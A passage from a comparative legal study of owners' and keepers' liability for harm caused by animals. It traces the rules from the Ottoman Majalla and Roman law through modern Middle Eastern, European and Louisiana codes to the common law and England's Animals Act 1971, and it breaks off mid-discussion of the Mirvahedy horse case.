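The Majalla's rules on animals date from 1872. Article 94, one of the code's opening maxims, repeats the rule that harm done by an animal creates no liability. Article 929 applies this rule to owners, with two exceptions. An owner must pay if he knows that his animal is eating someone's property and does nothing to stop it. He must also pay if he lets loose an animal known to be destructive, such as a bull that gores or a dog that bites, after a resident of the district or village has warned him to tie it up.

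The warning is much easier to give than in Jewish law, since any local resident can give it without going to court. The code still requires one, however, so the second exception does not cover an owner who has privately seen his dog bite but has received no warning from his neighbours. Similarly, the owner of a wall that is about to collapse pays for the damage only if someone entitled to complain has warned him and he has had time to pull it down.

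As expected of a Hanafi text, the code has no separate rule for damage done at night. A farmer owes nothing if his cow strays into a neighbour's wheat while he is asleep.

Articles 930 to 937 deal mainly with where the animal was and who had brought it there.

| Situation | Does the owner or rider pay? |
|---|---|
| The animal kicks or butts someone on its owner's land | No |
| It does so on another person's land, where its owner took it with permission | No |
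| Its owner took it onto another person's land without permission | Yes, for all damage |
| It broke loose and strayed onto another person's land | No |
| It collides with someone on the public road, or strikes with its head or forelegs, while a person rides, leads or drives it | Yes |
| It kicks with its hind legs, swishes its tail or splashes mud in the same circumstances | No |
| Someone stopped it or tied it up on the public road | Yes, for all damage, except in places set aside for animals |
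| Someone turned it loose on the public road | Yes |
| It tramples something while a person rides it | Yes, even on the rider's own land |
| It refuses the bit and its rider cannot hold it | No |

Article 930 deals with harm an animal does on its owner's own land. *Ottoman Majalla* makes the owner liable, but only because it omits the word "not". *Ottoman Civil Code* includes the word, and the next article makes sense only with it.

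Most of these results follow from transgression. Everyone has a right to ride on the public road, so a rider is liable only for harm he could have avoided, and the drafters assumed that he can't avoid a backward kick. Parking an animal there is itself a transgression because nobody has a right to do it, so a man who does is liable for the same kick. Trampling is different because the code treats the rider as having destroyed the thing directly, so he pays wherever it happens.

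The last three articles apply similar reasoning to animals that injure each other. If a man ties up his horse on his own land and a stranger ties another beside it without permission, the stranger pays if his horse kills the owner's, but has no claim if the owner's horse kills his. If neither man had a right to be there, the one who arrived second bears the loss whichever horse is killed.

The rule for a rider who cannot control his horse is the most lenient in the list. It has no exception for riders who knew beforehand that they couldn't.

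### Fault in Iranian law

Article 522 of Iran's Islamic Penal Code of 2013 requires anyone in possession of an animal to guard it if he knows that it may attack, and makes him liable if it injures someone through his fault. He is not liable if he did not know of the danger, unless his ignorance was itself his fault, a standard similar to constructive knowledge. Under a note to the article, keeping an animal one cannot restrain counts as fault. Another note applies the same rule to dangerous objects.

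Under the note to article 522, a man whose dog overpowers him is at fault for having the dog, even if he did everything he could to hold it. This resembles the Hanbali view that keeping a vicious dog is itself negligent, but fault under the note depends on the keeper's strength and means as well as the animal's temper.

Article 523 makes a householder who lets someone in liable for injuries from an animal on the premises, whether or not he knew it was dangerous. He is not liable if the visitor knew of the danger and the householder either did not know of it or could not remove it. Article 524 makes a rider who stops his animal on a public way liable for the resulting harm. Article 525 makes a person who provokes or frightens an animal liable for the resulting harm, unless he was defending himself.

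These rules are in the penal code because it governs blood money. The older Civil Code covers animal damage more generally. Under its article 334, the owner or possessor of an animal is liable only if he was at fault in guarding it. Anyone whose act leads an animal to do harm is liable for that harm.

Two Iranian academics argue in *Pathology of the Regulations Related to "Tort Due to Keeping Animals"* (2025) that Imami jurisprudence, from which Iranian law derives, never based liability on fault, and that the reference to fault in article 334 has distorted the law. Their main complaint is that municipalities, which have a duty to protect or control some animals, try to avoid compensating victims by arguing that they were not at fault. The academics also criticise the legislature for scattering the rules across unrelated statutes and for copying individual rulings out of old books instead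 of stating a general principle.

Ja'far al-Sadiq's answer about the hind legs gives them some support, since he asked what the rider controlled rather than how careful the rider had been. But both codes now include fault, and a judge cannot simply ignore it. The note on animals that a person can't restrain narrows the gap for private keepers, who are at fault as soon as they can't restrain the animal. It probably helps less against a city, which can deny that it ever kept the animal.

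### Jordan, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates

Jordan's Civil Code keeps the classical rule. According to Mansour (2021), in *المسؤولية المدنية عن جناية الحيوان* ("Civil liability for harm by animals"), article 289 opens with the maxim about the dumb beast. Mansour takes this to mean that nobody is punished for what the animal did. However, the keeper owes compensation if the victim proves that he failed to guard the animal properly.

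Egypt's Civil Code of 1948 instead puts the burden of proof on the animal's keeper. Article 176 makes the keeper liable, even if he does not own the animal and even if it had strayed or escaped, unless he proves that the accident had an external cause. This is the European approach, which French law bases on custody.

The United Arab Emirates has moved from the Jordanian model to the Egyptian one. Its 1985 code was based directly on the Jordanian code, with some provisions copied word for word, as al-Luhaibi notes in *The Methodology of UAETrans Civil Actions Law Concerning Tort* (2019). A new code replaced it on 1 June 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026).

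Article 269 of the new code, in the English text of the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), makes the keeper of an animal liable for any harm it causes unless he proves an external cause for which he is not responsible. Examples of external causes elsewhere in the code include force majeure and the act of a third party or of the victim. The keeper is whoever has actual control of the animal, and the law presumes this is the owner until someone proves otherwise.

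The difference matters most when nobody knows what went wrong. Suppose a dog with no history of biting slips its chain and bites a passer-by, and nobody can find out how it got loose. In Jordan the victim loses because she cannot show that the keeper guarded the dog badly. In Egypt and the Emirates she wins because the keeper cannot show an external cause. She would also have lost under the Majalla's general rule, since nobody had warned the owner about the dog.

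Some of the classical scheme remains in the Emirates. Under Article 247, a person who directly causes harm is still liable unconditionally. A person who causes harm indirectly is liable only if he transgressed, if he acted intentionally, or if his act "led to the harm". Read broadly, that last phrase could cover almost any indirect cause and leave little of the old requirement. Article 273 gives a right to use public facilities, subject to the safety of others, much as the Majalla did for the public road.

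The warning has survived as well, but its purpose is now to prevent harm. A neighbour's warning made the owner of a biting dog liable in an Ottoman village, whereas a keeper in the Emirates is liable without one. Under article 272, a person whom an animal threatens can demand that its keeper or owner deal with the danger, for example by tying up a dog before it bites. If he does nothing within a suitable time, she can ask a court to let her take the necessary measures at his expense. In an emergency she can act before getting the court's permission.

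## Animal damage in civil law systems

Egypt and the Emirates make an animal's keeper pay unless he proves an external cause, and the victim need not show what the keeper knew about the animal. Most European civil codes start from the same rule. Once a court has identified the keeper, the animal's previous behaviour rarely affects the victim's claim. This approach comes partly from Roman law and partly from the belief, which German judges state most openly, that nobody can reliably predict what an animal will do.

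### Paying or handing over the animal in Rome

The Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws (about 450 BCE), gave the victim a claim against the owner of a four-footed animal that had done damage. The owner could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal. Lawyers call this claim the *actio de pauperie*, from an old word for damage by animals. In the third century CE, the jurist Ulpian described *pauperies* as damage without any legal wrong, since an animal has no reason and so cannot commit one (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932).

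Roman law did not require the owner to be at fault either. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de pauperie*, finds it astonishing that the much older laws of Eshnunna and Hammurabi, under which an owner was liable only if he had been warned about his ox, relied more on fault than the Roman rule did.

Handing over the animal probably began as revenge. A law that Plutarch attributed to Solon of Athens required the owner of a biting dog to deliver it to the victim with a collar and a cord three cubits long, and gave the victim no money. As the Romans came to care more about compensation, their jurists treated surrender as a limit on what the owner could lose. If a mule worth 300 caused 1,000 in damage, its owner could give up the mule and lose only 300. If it caused only 100 in damage, the limit didn't help him, and he would pay the 100 and keep the mule. The limit left victims of nearly worthless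 animals badly undercompensated.

The jurists developed this limit in cases about slaves. A slave's owner lost the limit's protection if he knew what the slave was doing and could have stopped it, because he was then liable for his own wrong. Ulpian mentions no similar exception for the owner of a horse known to kick. But an owner had to pay in full if he falsely denied in court that the animal was his.

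In Roman law, the victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, even if someone else had owned it when it did the damage. In Jewish law, by contrast, a warned ox lost that status when it was sold. Klausberger thinks a Roman buyer could recover his loss from the seller, as the buyer of a slave could, so the Roman rule mainly spared victims from tracing earlier owners. If the animal died before the parties had formally agreed on the issue for trial, the claim lapsed.

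Ulpian allowed the claim when an animal acted "contrary to its nature", and his examples include a horse in the habit of kicking and an ox in the habit of butting. The examples are puzzling because kicking seems to be in the nature of a horse that often kicks. Medieval commentators took the phrase to refer to the nature of the species. Klausberger reads it as describing the special danger of tame animals, which can suddenly turn wild, and suggests that Ulpian mentioned habits to make clear that the owner was liable whether or not the animal had behaved this way before.

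If someone else was at fault, that person could be liable instead of the owner. If a driver overloaded his mule and it threw its load onto a passer-by, the driver was liable under the *lex Aquilia*, a statute on wrongful damage, and the owner was not. The same applied to a person who hurt a horse and made it kick, or who failed to hold a dog he was leading when somebody stronger could have held it. But the owner was liable if the horse kicked a man who was only patting it. The jurist Gaius considered a driver negligent if he was too weak to control his mules, since nobody should take on a task that he knows, or ought to know, his weakness makes dangerous to others. The note in Iran's penal code on animals that a person cannot restrain has much the same effect.

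The *actio de pauperie* did not cover wild beasts. Ulpian explained that a bear stopped belonging to anyone once it escaped, so there was no owner to sue. The aediles, the magistrates in charge of Rome's streets and markets, dealt with part of this problem in an edict. The version translated in *The Institutes of Justinian* (Moyle, 1913) forbade keeping a dog, boar, bear or lion near a public road. If the animal hurt a free person, the owner paid a sum the judge considered fair, and for other harm he paid double the damage. The offence was keeping the animal there, so the victim did not have to prove that it had attacked before.

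Cursi (2025), in *La Lex Pesolania de cane*, conjectures that a lost statute, the *lex Pesolania*, added a duty to tie up dangerous dogs in public places during the day. The conjecture is based on the only ancient passage that mentions the law. Klausberger (2011), in *Vom Tierdelikt zur Gefährdungshaftung*, traces the development from the Roman remedies to modern strict liability.

### French custody

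French law dropped the choice to surrender the animal. Under article 1243 of the Civil Code, which was article 1385 until 2016, the owner or user of an animal is liable for the damage it causes, even if it was lost or had escaped (English text in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1243 of the French Civil Code*). According to *Holland v. Buckley* (1974), a dog-bite decision in which the Supreme Court of Louisiana reviewed the French history, the drafters of 1804 adopted this rule because they attributed the damage to the owner's lack of care and thought that nothing belonging to one person should be able to harm another without reparation.

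The two reasons lead to different rules. If liability rests on lack of care, an owner should be able to avoid it by proving that he was careful. The nineteenth-century commentator Laurent would have allowed this defence, although he thought the slightest fault enough to make the owner liable. If liability rests on ownership or use, care is irrelevant. The French courts took this second view. They do not excuse a keeper who proves that he was careful or did not know his animal was vicious, and he owes a victim the same amount whether or not the animal has hurt anyone before.

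The main dispute is therefore often about who the keeper was. Delebecque's French law course, *La responsabilité du fait des bâtiments ou du fait des animaux*, explains that the "user" in article 1243 is the person who has custody. An owner transfers custody by leaving the animal with a vet for treatment, a farrier for shoeing or someone who looks after it during a holiday. The owner keeps custody if a friend or an employee merely takes the animal for a walk. French courts have sometimes divided custody of a manufactured thing between its maker and its user, but for an animal they normally look for a single keeper.

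French courts examined the limits of custody after an accident at a bull-running event in July 2012. Riders were escorting two bulls past spectators when one rider's horse bolted and hit a man, who suffered a head injury, fell into a coma and spent more than a month in hospital. The rider owned the horse, but a bull breeder supervising the event had set the route, chosen the riders and told each of them where to ride. The appeal court in Nîmes decided that these powers had given the breeder custody of the horse. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, disagreed in *Deuxième chambre civile — 16 juillet 2020* (2020). It reasoned that the breeder was not the rider's employer and that a power to give instructions was not enough to transfer custody. The rider still had at least the use and control of his own horse, so custody could not have passed to the breeder.

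The victim has to prove that the animal played an active part in the accident. If it was moving and touched him, the court presumes this. Otherwise he must show that it behaved abnormally. In a 2019 case that Delebecque describes, two large dogs playing together ran down a bank towards two horses. The dogs stopped at least ten metres away and showed no aggression, but the horses panicked and a rider fell. The court held that the dogs' behaviour was abnormal enough to have caused the fall.

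A keeper can escape liability by proving force majeure, meaning an outside event that he could neither foresee nor resist. The victim's own fault, or acceptance of the risk, may reduce what the keeper owes. In the bull-running case, the injured spectator was standing near a refreshment stall, outside the protected area. The Nîmes court found neither force majeure nor fault on the spectator's part, because the organisers had put up too few barriers and had not told anyone to move.

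Belgium used the French text until recently, but its new rule is stricter. Malengreau (2025) explains in *De l'article 1385 de l'ancien Code civil à l'article 6.17* that under the old rule, the keeper could avoid liability by proving that the real cause was force majeure or another person's conduct, provided that the animal had not behaved abnormally or unpredictably. Under the new article 6.17, the keeper is liable even for force majeure. If a third party provoked the animal, the keeper must still compensate the victim in full and then try to recover the money from the third party, so the keeper bears the risk that the third party cannot pay. A victim who provoked the animal through his own fault cannot rely on the strict rule unless he is under twelve.

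### Pets, working animals and the specific danger in Germany

Under section 833 of the German Civil Code (*BGB*), an animal's keeper is strictly liable if it kills or injures someone or damages property. But if it is a domestic animal that serves the keeper's occupation, business or subsistence, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that such care would not have prevented the damage. Lawyers call animals covered by this defence useful animals, such as a shepherd's dog, and all others luxury animals, such as a family dog. The Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* (2026), a guide for conservation groups, notes that deer in a commercial park count as luxury animals because the defence covers only domestic species.

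Schmeilzl (2015) writes in *Tort claims based on animal attacks in Germany* that the strict rule applies "even if the keeper has done nothing wrong" and the animal has never attacked anyone. The keeper is the person who makes the lasting decisions about the animal and has it for his own benefit. To identify the keeper, courts look at who pays for the animal's food and insurance and who bears the loss if it dies. Someone who agrees by contract to supervise the animal is a guardian under section 834 and is liable to third parties unless he proves that he took reasonable care.

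German and French law can therefore hold different people responsible for the same animal. In September 2011 the owner of a Border Collie cross left it at a boarding kennel for ten days. The kennel's operator said it bit her on the lips two days later as she was taking off its lead. The lower courts dismissed her claim against the owner on the ground that she had taken over full control of the dog in the course of her business. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, reversed this in *Tierhalterhaftung wegen Hundebiss* (2014). It held that the owner was still the keeper, although he could not influence the dog during its stay. In France custody would normally have passed to the kennel, so the operator would have had no claim against the owner under article 1243.

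The harm must also result from the specific danger of animals. The Bundesgerichtshof describes this danger as an animal's unpredictable or instinctive behaviour, and a dog bite normally qualifies. The rule does not apply if the animal contributes no energy of its own. The Lifescape Project gives the example of carriage horses that only follow the coachman's instructions.

However, human direction does not always rule out the animal danger. In a case summarised in uniVersa's *Urteil* (2025), a girl called her father's dog back to keep it out of a walker's way. As the dog moved, its long lead wrapped around the walker's leg, and she fell and broke her shin. The walker's health insurer claimed €11,639 from the father and won, because the dog's own movement and strength had pulled the lead.

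In *Anleinpflicht für Hunde* (2026), the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) said that parliament introduced strict liability under section 833 more than a century ago because animal behaviour is unpredictable. An unleashed chihuahua, at most 23 centimetres tall, ran at a heavily pregnant woman in a park in Ansbach. She backed away, fell and broke her upper arm. The trial court cut her damages by 80%, reasoning that a sensible person would not run from a dog that showed no aggression. The appeal court removed the reduction and awarded her about €1,574. It held that a walker does not have to work out whether an approaching dog is friendly, because even an objective observer cannot be sure.

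This is an argument against making the victim prove what the keeper knew. A friendly dog with a clean record is less likely to bite, but it still may, and someone must then pay for the harm. The argument does not show that records are useless, and in the kennel case the Bundesgerichtshof itself remarked that an owner often knows his animal's peculiarities better than a professional does. The court also refused to borrow a defence from the road traffic statute, because each strict liability rule has its own history and purpose. That reasoning bears on the German debate about extending section 833 to AI.

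### Due care in Switzerland

Switzerland gives every keeper a defence that Germany reserves for the keepers of working animals. Article 56 of *The Code of Obligations* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1911) makes the keeper liable unless he proves that he took all due care in keeping and supervising the animal, or that the damage would have happened anyway. If someone else or their animal provoked the keeper's animal, he can seek to recover what he paid.

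Under Swiss law, as in Egypt and the Emirates, the keeper is liable if nobody can find out how his dog got loose. But if he shows that the gate was sound and locked, and that a storm brought it down, the victim may receive nothing. The Swiss rule is therefore closer to negligence than the French rule is, except that the keeper bears the burden of proof.

### Louisiana brings knowledge back

Louisiana has a civil code although it is in a common law country. In 1808 it copied its rule on animals, article 2321, almost word for word from a French draft. A revision in 1825 added a version of the Roman rule of surrender, drawn from Spanish law. An owner whose animal had strayed for more than a day could give it to the victim instead of paying damages, unless he had turned a dangerous animal loose.

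From 1901, Louisiana judges read common law ideas into the article. Some required the victim to prove both that the animal had a dangerous propensity and that its owner knew of it, so in practice owners were often not liable for a dog's first bite. The Supreme Court of Louisiana ended this in 1974, in a case where a German shepherd had run across a street, seized a poodle and bitten the man who picked the poodle up. The trial judge had dismissed the man's claim because nobody had known the German shepherd to be vicious. The Supreme Court ruled that the knowledge test had no basis in the code. It reasoned that the owner had created the risk for his own use or pleasure, so he should bear the loss rather than an innocent passer-by. Chief Justice Sanders dissented, objecting that the ruling would also make owners strictly liable for cats, geese and chickens.

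The legislature moved towards his view in 1996. Under the current text, reproduced in Justia's *Art. 2321. Damage caused by animals; livestock* (2025), the owner of an animal other than a dog is liable only if he knew or should have known that its behaviour would cause damage, could have prevented the damage with reasonable care, and failed to take that care. This is less strict than New York's knowledge rule for dogs, because the victim must prove carelessness as well as knowledge. Amendments in 2024 and 2025 added a separate provision for escaped livestock, under which liability also depends on the owner's care.

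Dogs remain under strict liability because the bill was amended in committee. One representative worried that it would weaken the liability of all animal owners, and a law professor proposed an exception for dogs. The exception covers injuries that the owner "could have prevented" and that the victim did not provoke. Read literally, the exception would cover nearly every bite, since an owner could always have kept the dog indoors.

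The Supreme Court of Louisiana limited dog owners' liability in *Dustin Pepper v. Thomas Seth Triplet* (2004). Pepper had opened his neighbour's gate without permission to fetch his son's football, and the neighbour's dog, Bandit, bit him on the hand and stomach. The trial judge awarded him $37,623.92. The Supreme Court reversed the award and held that a victim must show that the dog posed an unreasonable risk of harm, which courts decide by weighing the danger against the dog's usefulness. Bandit posed no such risk to the public because he was behind a secure fence. The result was the same even though his owner knew that, a few weeks earlier, Bandit had bitten a boy who climbed into the yard. A victim in Louisiana does not have to prove that the owner knew of any danger, and such proof may not be enough to establish liability.

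### Where knowledge still matters

Where a keeper has to prove that he took care, his knowledge of the animal still matters because it raises the standard of care he has to meet. The Lifescape Project advises that a horse that has kicked someone needs closer supervision and that animals with a history of escaping need stronger precautions. A German farmer who uses the same fence after two escapes will find it hard to rely on the defence for working animals. A Swiss dog owner who knows that his dog bites and walks it without a muzzle should also find it hard to prove that he took care.

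Fault can also affect how the people responsible divide the loss. If a German keeper and a guardian are both liable, the victim can choose whom to sue, and whoever pays can recover part of the money from the other according to their share of responsibility or their contract. An owner who hid his dog's history from a kennel would probably bear most of the loss in the end. In France, when an animal and a car are both involved in an accident, the keeper and the driver share the compensation in proportion to their faults.

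The victim's knowledge of the risk can also reduce a claim. German courts may reduce the claim of someone who knew of a specific risk and accepted it, although a "Beware of the dog" sign is usually not specific enough. In Louisiana, Pepper admitted that he knew Bandit was territorial, and even the trial judge who ruled in his favour assigned him a quarter of the fault. The Bundesgerichtshof (2016) held that when two dogs are involved, the danger from the victim's own dog may reduce his claim even if he was not at fault.

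### One bite under four codes

Suppose a woman leaves her pet dog, which has never bitten anyone, at a kennel for a week. A kennel employee is walking it on a short lead when it lunges at a passer-by and bites his hand, which costs him 10,000 in treatment and lost wages. He did not provoke it, and neither the owner nor the kennel was careless. In a second version, the dog had already bitten two people, and the owner knew this but did not tell the kennel.

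| Code | The dog had never bitten | The owner hid two earlier bites |
|---|---|---|
| France, article 1243 | The kennel pays | The kennel pays, and can probably recover from the owner |
| Germany, sections 833 and 834 | The owner pays | The owner pays |
| Switzerland, article 56 | Probably nobody pays | The owner pays if she is still the keeper |
| Louisiana, article 2321 | The owner pays only if the dog posed an unreasonable risk | The owner probably pays |

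In France the kennel keeps custody of the dog while an employee walks it, and is liable even if it took care. In Germany the owner remains the keeper during a week's stay, so she is liable even though she was not there. The kennel is only a guardian and avoids liability if it proves that it took care. If the owner concealed the earlier bites, the passer-by can probably sue her in negligence as well, as in a case where the Bundesgerichtshof (2015) held a wolfhound's owner liable both as keeper and in negligence for failing to fence it in or watch it properly.

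The Swiss result depends most on the dog's history. If the dog has a clean record, the keeper can cite a sound lead and a competent handler as evidence of due care, and the passer-by bears the 10,000 himself. An owner who said nothing about two earlier bites can hardly claim to have taken all due care. In Louisiana, ignorance would not excuse the owner, but the passer-by must persuade the court that a quiet dog on a short lead was an unreasonable risk. The earlier bites make that much easier, since this dog was on a public pavement, whereas Bandit was behind a fence.

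If the animal were a pet cat that had never hurt anyone, the French, German and Swiss answers would stay the same. In Louisiana the passer-by would almost certainly lose, because he would have to prove that the owner knew or should have known that the cat would hurt someone.

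## Animal damage in the common law

The knowledge test that Louisiana's judges read into their code came from the common law. Lawyers call it *scienter*, from the Latin of the old writ, which accused a defendant of "knowingly" keeping a dangerous animal. To establish strict liability for harm by a tame kind of animal, the victim must prove that this particular animal had a dangerous propensity and that its keeper knew of it. For a wild kind, the law presumes that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous, and no evidence can rebut this.

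The leading case on knowledge is *May v Burdett* (1846), in which a monkey bit Sophia May. Her lawyers alleged that its keeper knew it was apt to bite, but not that he had been careless. The court held that this was enough, because it was wrong to keep such an animal at all once he knew its habits. Ireland's Law Reform Commission notes in a 1977 working paper that the court did not have to decide whether monkeys were wild, since the keeper knew this one was apt to bite. A stronger cage would not have given him a defence if the monkey had escaped from it, whereas Maimonides excused the owner of a warned ox who had taken ordinary care.

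### Wild and tame kinds

In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant on show in London attacked a man. The jury found that its exhibitors had not known it was dangerous. The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway, because elephants were not harmless by nature and people in England had not domesticated them.

An individual animal's good character makes no difference to whether the law treats it as dangerous. *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) recounts *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), in which Emmie Behrens was appearing in a booth at the circus's funfair. Her manager had brought a small dog, against the circus's rules, and it snapped at a trained Burmese elephant called Bullu. Bullu chased the dog and knocked down the booth, and the falling timber seriously injured Behrens. The judge, Devlin, thought Bullu no more dangerous than a cow, but he had to treat her like a wild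 elephant. He also rejected an argument that Burmese elephants should count separately because people in Burma had tamed them, since *Filburn* had already classed all elephants as dangerous.

English judges were more willing to consider how animals are kept abroad in *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940). A visitor to the zoo in Regent's Park was feeding apples to an Arabian camel when it bit and crushed his hand. Experts testified that camels were not wild anywhere in the world and worked everywhere as domestic animals. The court therefore classed the camel as tame, and the visitor lost because the zoo did not know of any earlier bite. The Law Reform Commission found the test for classifying a species unclear. Judges might have been asking whether the species was untamed, foreign or dangerous, and these questions give different answers for a circus zebra. This uncertainty matters only the first time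 a court classifies a species, because the classification is a question of law and later courts follow the precedent.

Judges in British-ruled Burma refused to apply *Filburn* to working elephants. In a case from 1900, the owner of an elephant called Do sued the owner of another, Kya Gyi, which had fatally wounded it. The court in Upper Burma held that Do's owner had to prove negligence. People there used elephants so widely that the court thought it would be manifestly unjust to make an owner pay without proof that he had been careless or knew the animal was vicious. The judges thought the distinction between wild and tame animals unnecessary, since the care a keeper owed would vary with the kind of animal and its disposition. If Kya Gyi's owner knew the elephant was vicious, that would be important evidence of negligence. They suggested that the burden of proof might be different for a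 tiger or a bear.

Burmese elephants were just as strong in Burma as at an English funfair, but people in Burma lived and worked with them, so many people benefited from the animals and knew what to expect. In England almost nobody had an elephant, and a visitor to a funfair had no experience with them.

### What the keeper of a tame animal must know

For a tame animal, the claimant had to show that it had a propensity to do the kind of injury that occurred. Irish judges did not apply this requirement very narrowly. In *Quinn v Quinn*, two sows got into a neighbour's part of a shared stall and ate two of his cow's teats, and the cow died. The neighbour won because the sows' owner knew they had already killed poultry. The rabbis would probably have decided the case differently, because they treated an ox warned for small animals as unwarned for large ones.

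To hold a keeper liable, English courts required actual knowledge of the animal's habits, but the keeper could acquire that knowledge through someone else. In one case, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, summarises American law in a series of Restatements, which courts often adopt although they are not statutes. Under section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. The section defines a wild animal as one that belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure people unless restrained. This definition excludes wild rabbits because they are unlikely to injure people.

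Section 23 makes an animal's owner or possessor strictly liable for harm that results from dangerous tendencies abnormal for the animal's category, if he knows or has reason to know of those tendencies. If a horse known to kick instead bolts into a cyclist, section 23 does not make its owner liable.

"Reason to know" is narrower than constructive knowledge, which is enough in New York. In the Restatements, a person has reason to know a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, and he has no duty to investigate. One postal worker in Flanders suggested that the Goodfellows might have camera footage of their dog attacking the windows. If the footage existed and they had never watched it, they could argue that they had no reason to know of the danger. A New York jury could still decide that they should have known.

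An owner can learn that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone, and a growl or a lunge at a passer-by may be enough. Lawyers often sum up the knowledge requirement misleadingly by saying that every dog gets one free bite. The Texas Real Estate Research Center (1994) repeated the saying in a guide for landowners, and the title of Barclay Damon's *Not Every Dog Gets a Free Bite* (2025) plays on it. In the English case of *Curtis v Betts*, a bull mastiff called Max savaged a ten-year-old boy's face while the dog's owners were putting it into a Land Rover. The owners knew that their dogs jumped up at a school gate and growled at people going past, and the court held that this gave them the necessary knowledge. In Flanders's case, Halligan also relied on a fight with another dog during training, and on the Goodfellows' failure to explain why they never let strangers into the house.

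In much of the United States, the first victim may have a claim under a statute or in negligence even when the owner had no warning, so the saying is also wrong there to imply that the victim gets nothing.

### Dog-bite statutes and the return of negligence

Most American states have statutes that make dog owners liable for at least some injuries without proof that they knew the dog was dangerous. California's statute makes the owner liable if the dog bites someone in a public place or lawfully on private property, regardless of the dog's record or what the owner knew. It covers only bites, so a pedestrian whom a dog knocks over must rely on the common law. In Florida, an owner can avoid strict liability to most victims on his own premises by displaying a prominent sign with the words "Bad Dog".

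New York's statute helps victims less. LawFuel's *New York’s Dual-Path Dog Bite Liability* explains that victims who wanted compensation beyond medical costs still had to sue under the common law, which from 2006 required them to prove that the owner knew the dog was dangerous.

In *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), a carpenter was repairing cow mattresses in a section of a dairy barn where a breeding bull roamed freely. Nobody had told him about the bull, which charged and repeatedly slammed him into the pipes of a stall. He argued that breeding bulls are dangerous as a class, so the farmer should have restrained this one or warned him. New York's highest court took this to mean that the farmer should have known of a vicious propensity because of the kind of animal it was, and held that New York did not recognise such constructive knowledge. The court also allowed no separate claim in negligence, so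 the carpenter lost.

Lower courts applied the ruling with growing discomfort. One court felt bound to reject the claim of a person hit by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy city street, but called the result "most unsatisfactory". When Halligan's court overruled *Bard* on this point in 2025, it joined a large majority of states. Her opinion cites a 2015 dissent in which Judge Fahey counted some 36 states that recognised negligence as a separate ground for liability for animal injuries. Texas had made a similar change in 1994, when an appeal court in Houston let a mail carrier sue for negligence after he stepped back from a large dog, tripped and hit his head. The dog had not attacked him and had no vicious history.

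New York's two grounds of liability are now those of the older Restatement (Second). According to one of its comments on negligence, even ordinarily gentle animals are likely to be dangerous in particular circumstances, and their owners must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. For example, a gentle dog with puppies may bite a child who comes near her. Her owner is liable if he carelessly let the child near her, but not if he took reasonable care. In England, he may be liable even if he took reasonable care.

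### England's Animals Act 1971

Parliament replaced scienter with the Animals Act 1971. Section 2(1) makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species strictly liable for any damage it causes, regardless of the keeper's precautions or knowledge. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Domestic use abroad no longer counts, so a court today might well class the Regent's Park camel as dangerous.

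A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, or who heads a household in which a child under 16 owns or possesses it. An animal may therefore have two keepers, and one can sue the other.

For all other species, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable only if the claimant satisfies three conditions:

- (a) The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
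- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or that they normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal counts as his, as does that of a child under 16 in his household who is also a keeper.

Courts have read "likely" in condition (a) as "reasonably to be expected", so the claimant does not have to show that damage was probable. A claim can still fail on this condition, as one did after Hector, a Great Dane weighing 12.5 stone (about 79 kilograms), bounded into a runner beside a river in Leeds. The runner fell and badly broke his ankle, but Hector's owner was not liable because the dog had never done more than bark at people from a few metres away. For horses and cattle, claimants can usually rely on severity instead,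 since a collision with such a heavy animal is likely to be serious.

The simplest cases under condition (b) involve an animal with an unusual trait. One dog attacked people carrying handbags, and a horse called Sebastian was terrified of farm machinery. Like an ox that gores at the sound of a ram's horn, each was dangerous in a way that others of its species are not. The words about particular times and circumstances have caused much more trouble.

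In its 1967 report, England's Law Commission recommended strict liability for a tame animal if its keeper knew that it was dangerous. The draft clause, set out in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), required nothing more. Carr (2021), in *Ford v Seymour-Williams*, explains that Parliament added condition (b) after critics objected that the draft would make keepers liable too often, even when the animal had behaved quite normally.

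Claimants depend on section 2(2) because negligence claims over animals usually fail in England. In one claim that succeeded, seven Jack Russell terriers ran onto a neighbour's property and bit a small child more than 100 times. No expert could cite a similar attack by the breed. But the owner knew that his dogs had scavenged together, and the court held that a loose pack posed a real risk to a small child.

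### The Henleys' horses

Just after midnight one night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed in Devon when a horse ran across the road and crashed into his car, seriously injuring him. The horse was one of three that had stampeded out of Andrew and Susan Henley's field. The horses had knocked down an electric fence and a wooden one, then run for about a mile. Something had frightened them badly, but nobody knows what.

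The trial judge found that the Henleys had fenced the field properly, so the negligence claim failed. By the final appeal, both sides accepted that the damage was likely to be severe and that the Henleys knew how frightened horses behave, so only condition (b) was still in dispute. The Henleys' horses had behaved as any horse does when sufficiently alarmed, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, had to decide whether this was enough for strict liability.

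In an earlier case, *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), the Court of Appeal had suggested that condition (b) covers only abnormal animals, and that the words about particular times and circumstances only refine what counts as abnormal. On this view, the keeper of a dog that is savage all the time cannot call it normal by pointing out that any bitch with puppies may be savage. But a horse that kicks when someone comes up suddenly behind it is behaving normally, so its keeper isn't strictly liable. One of the judges, Oliver, could not believe that Parliament had meant to impose liability for essentially normal behaviour.

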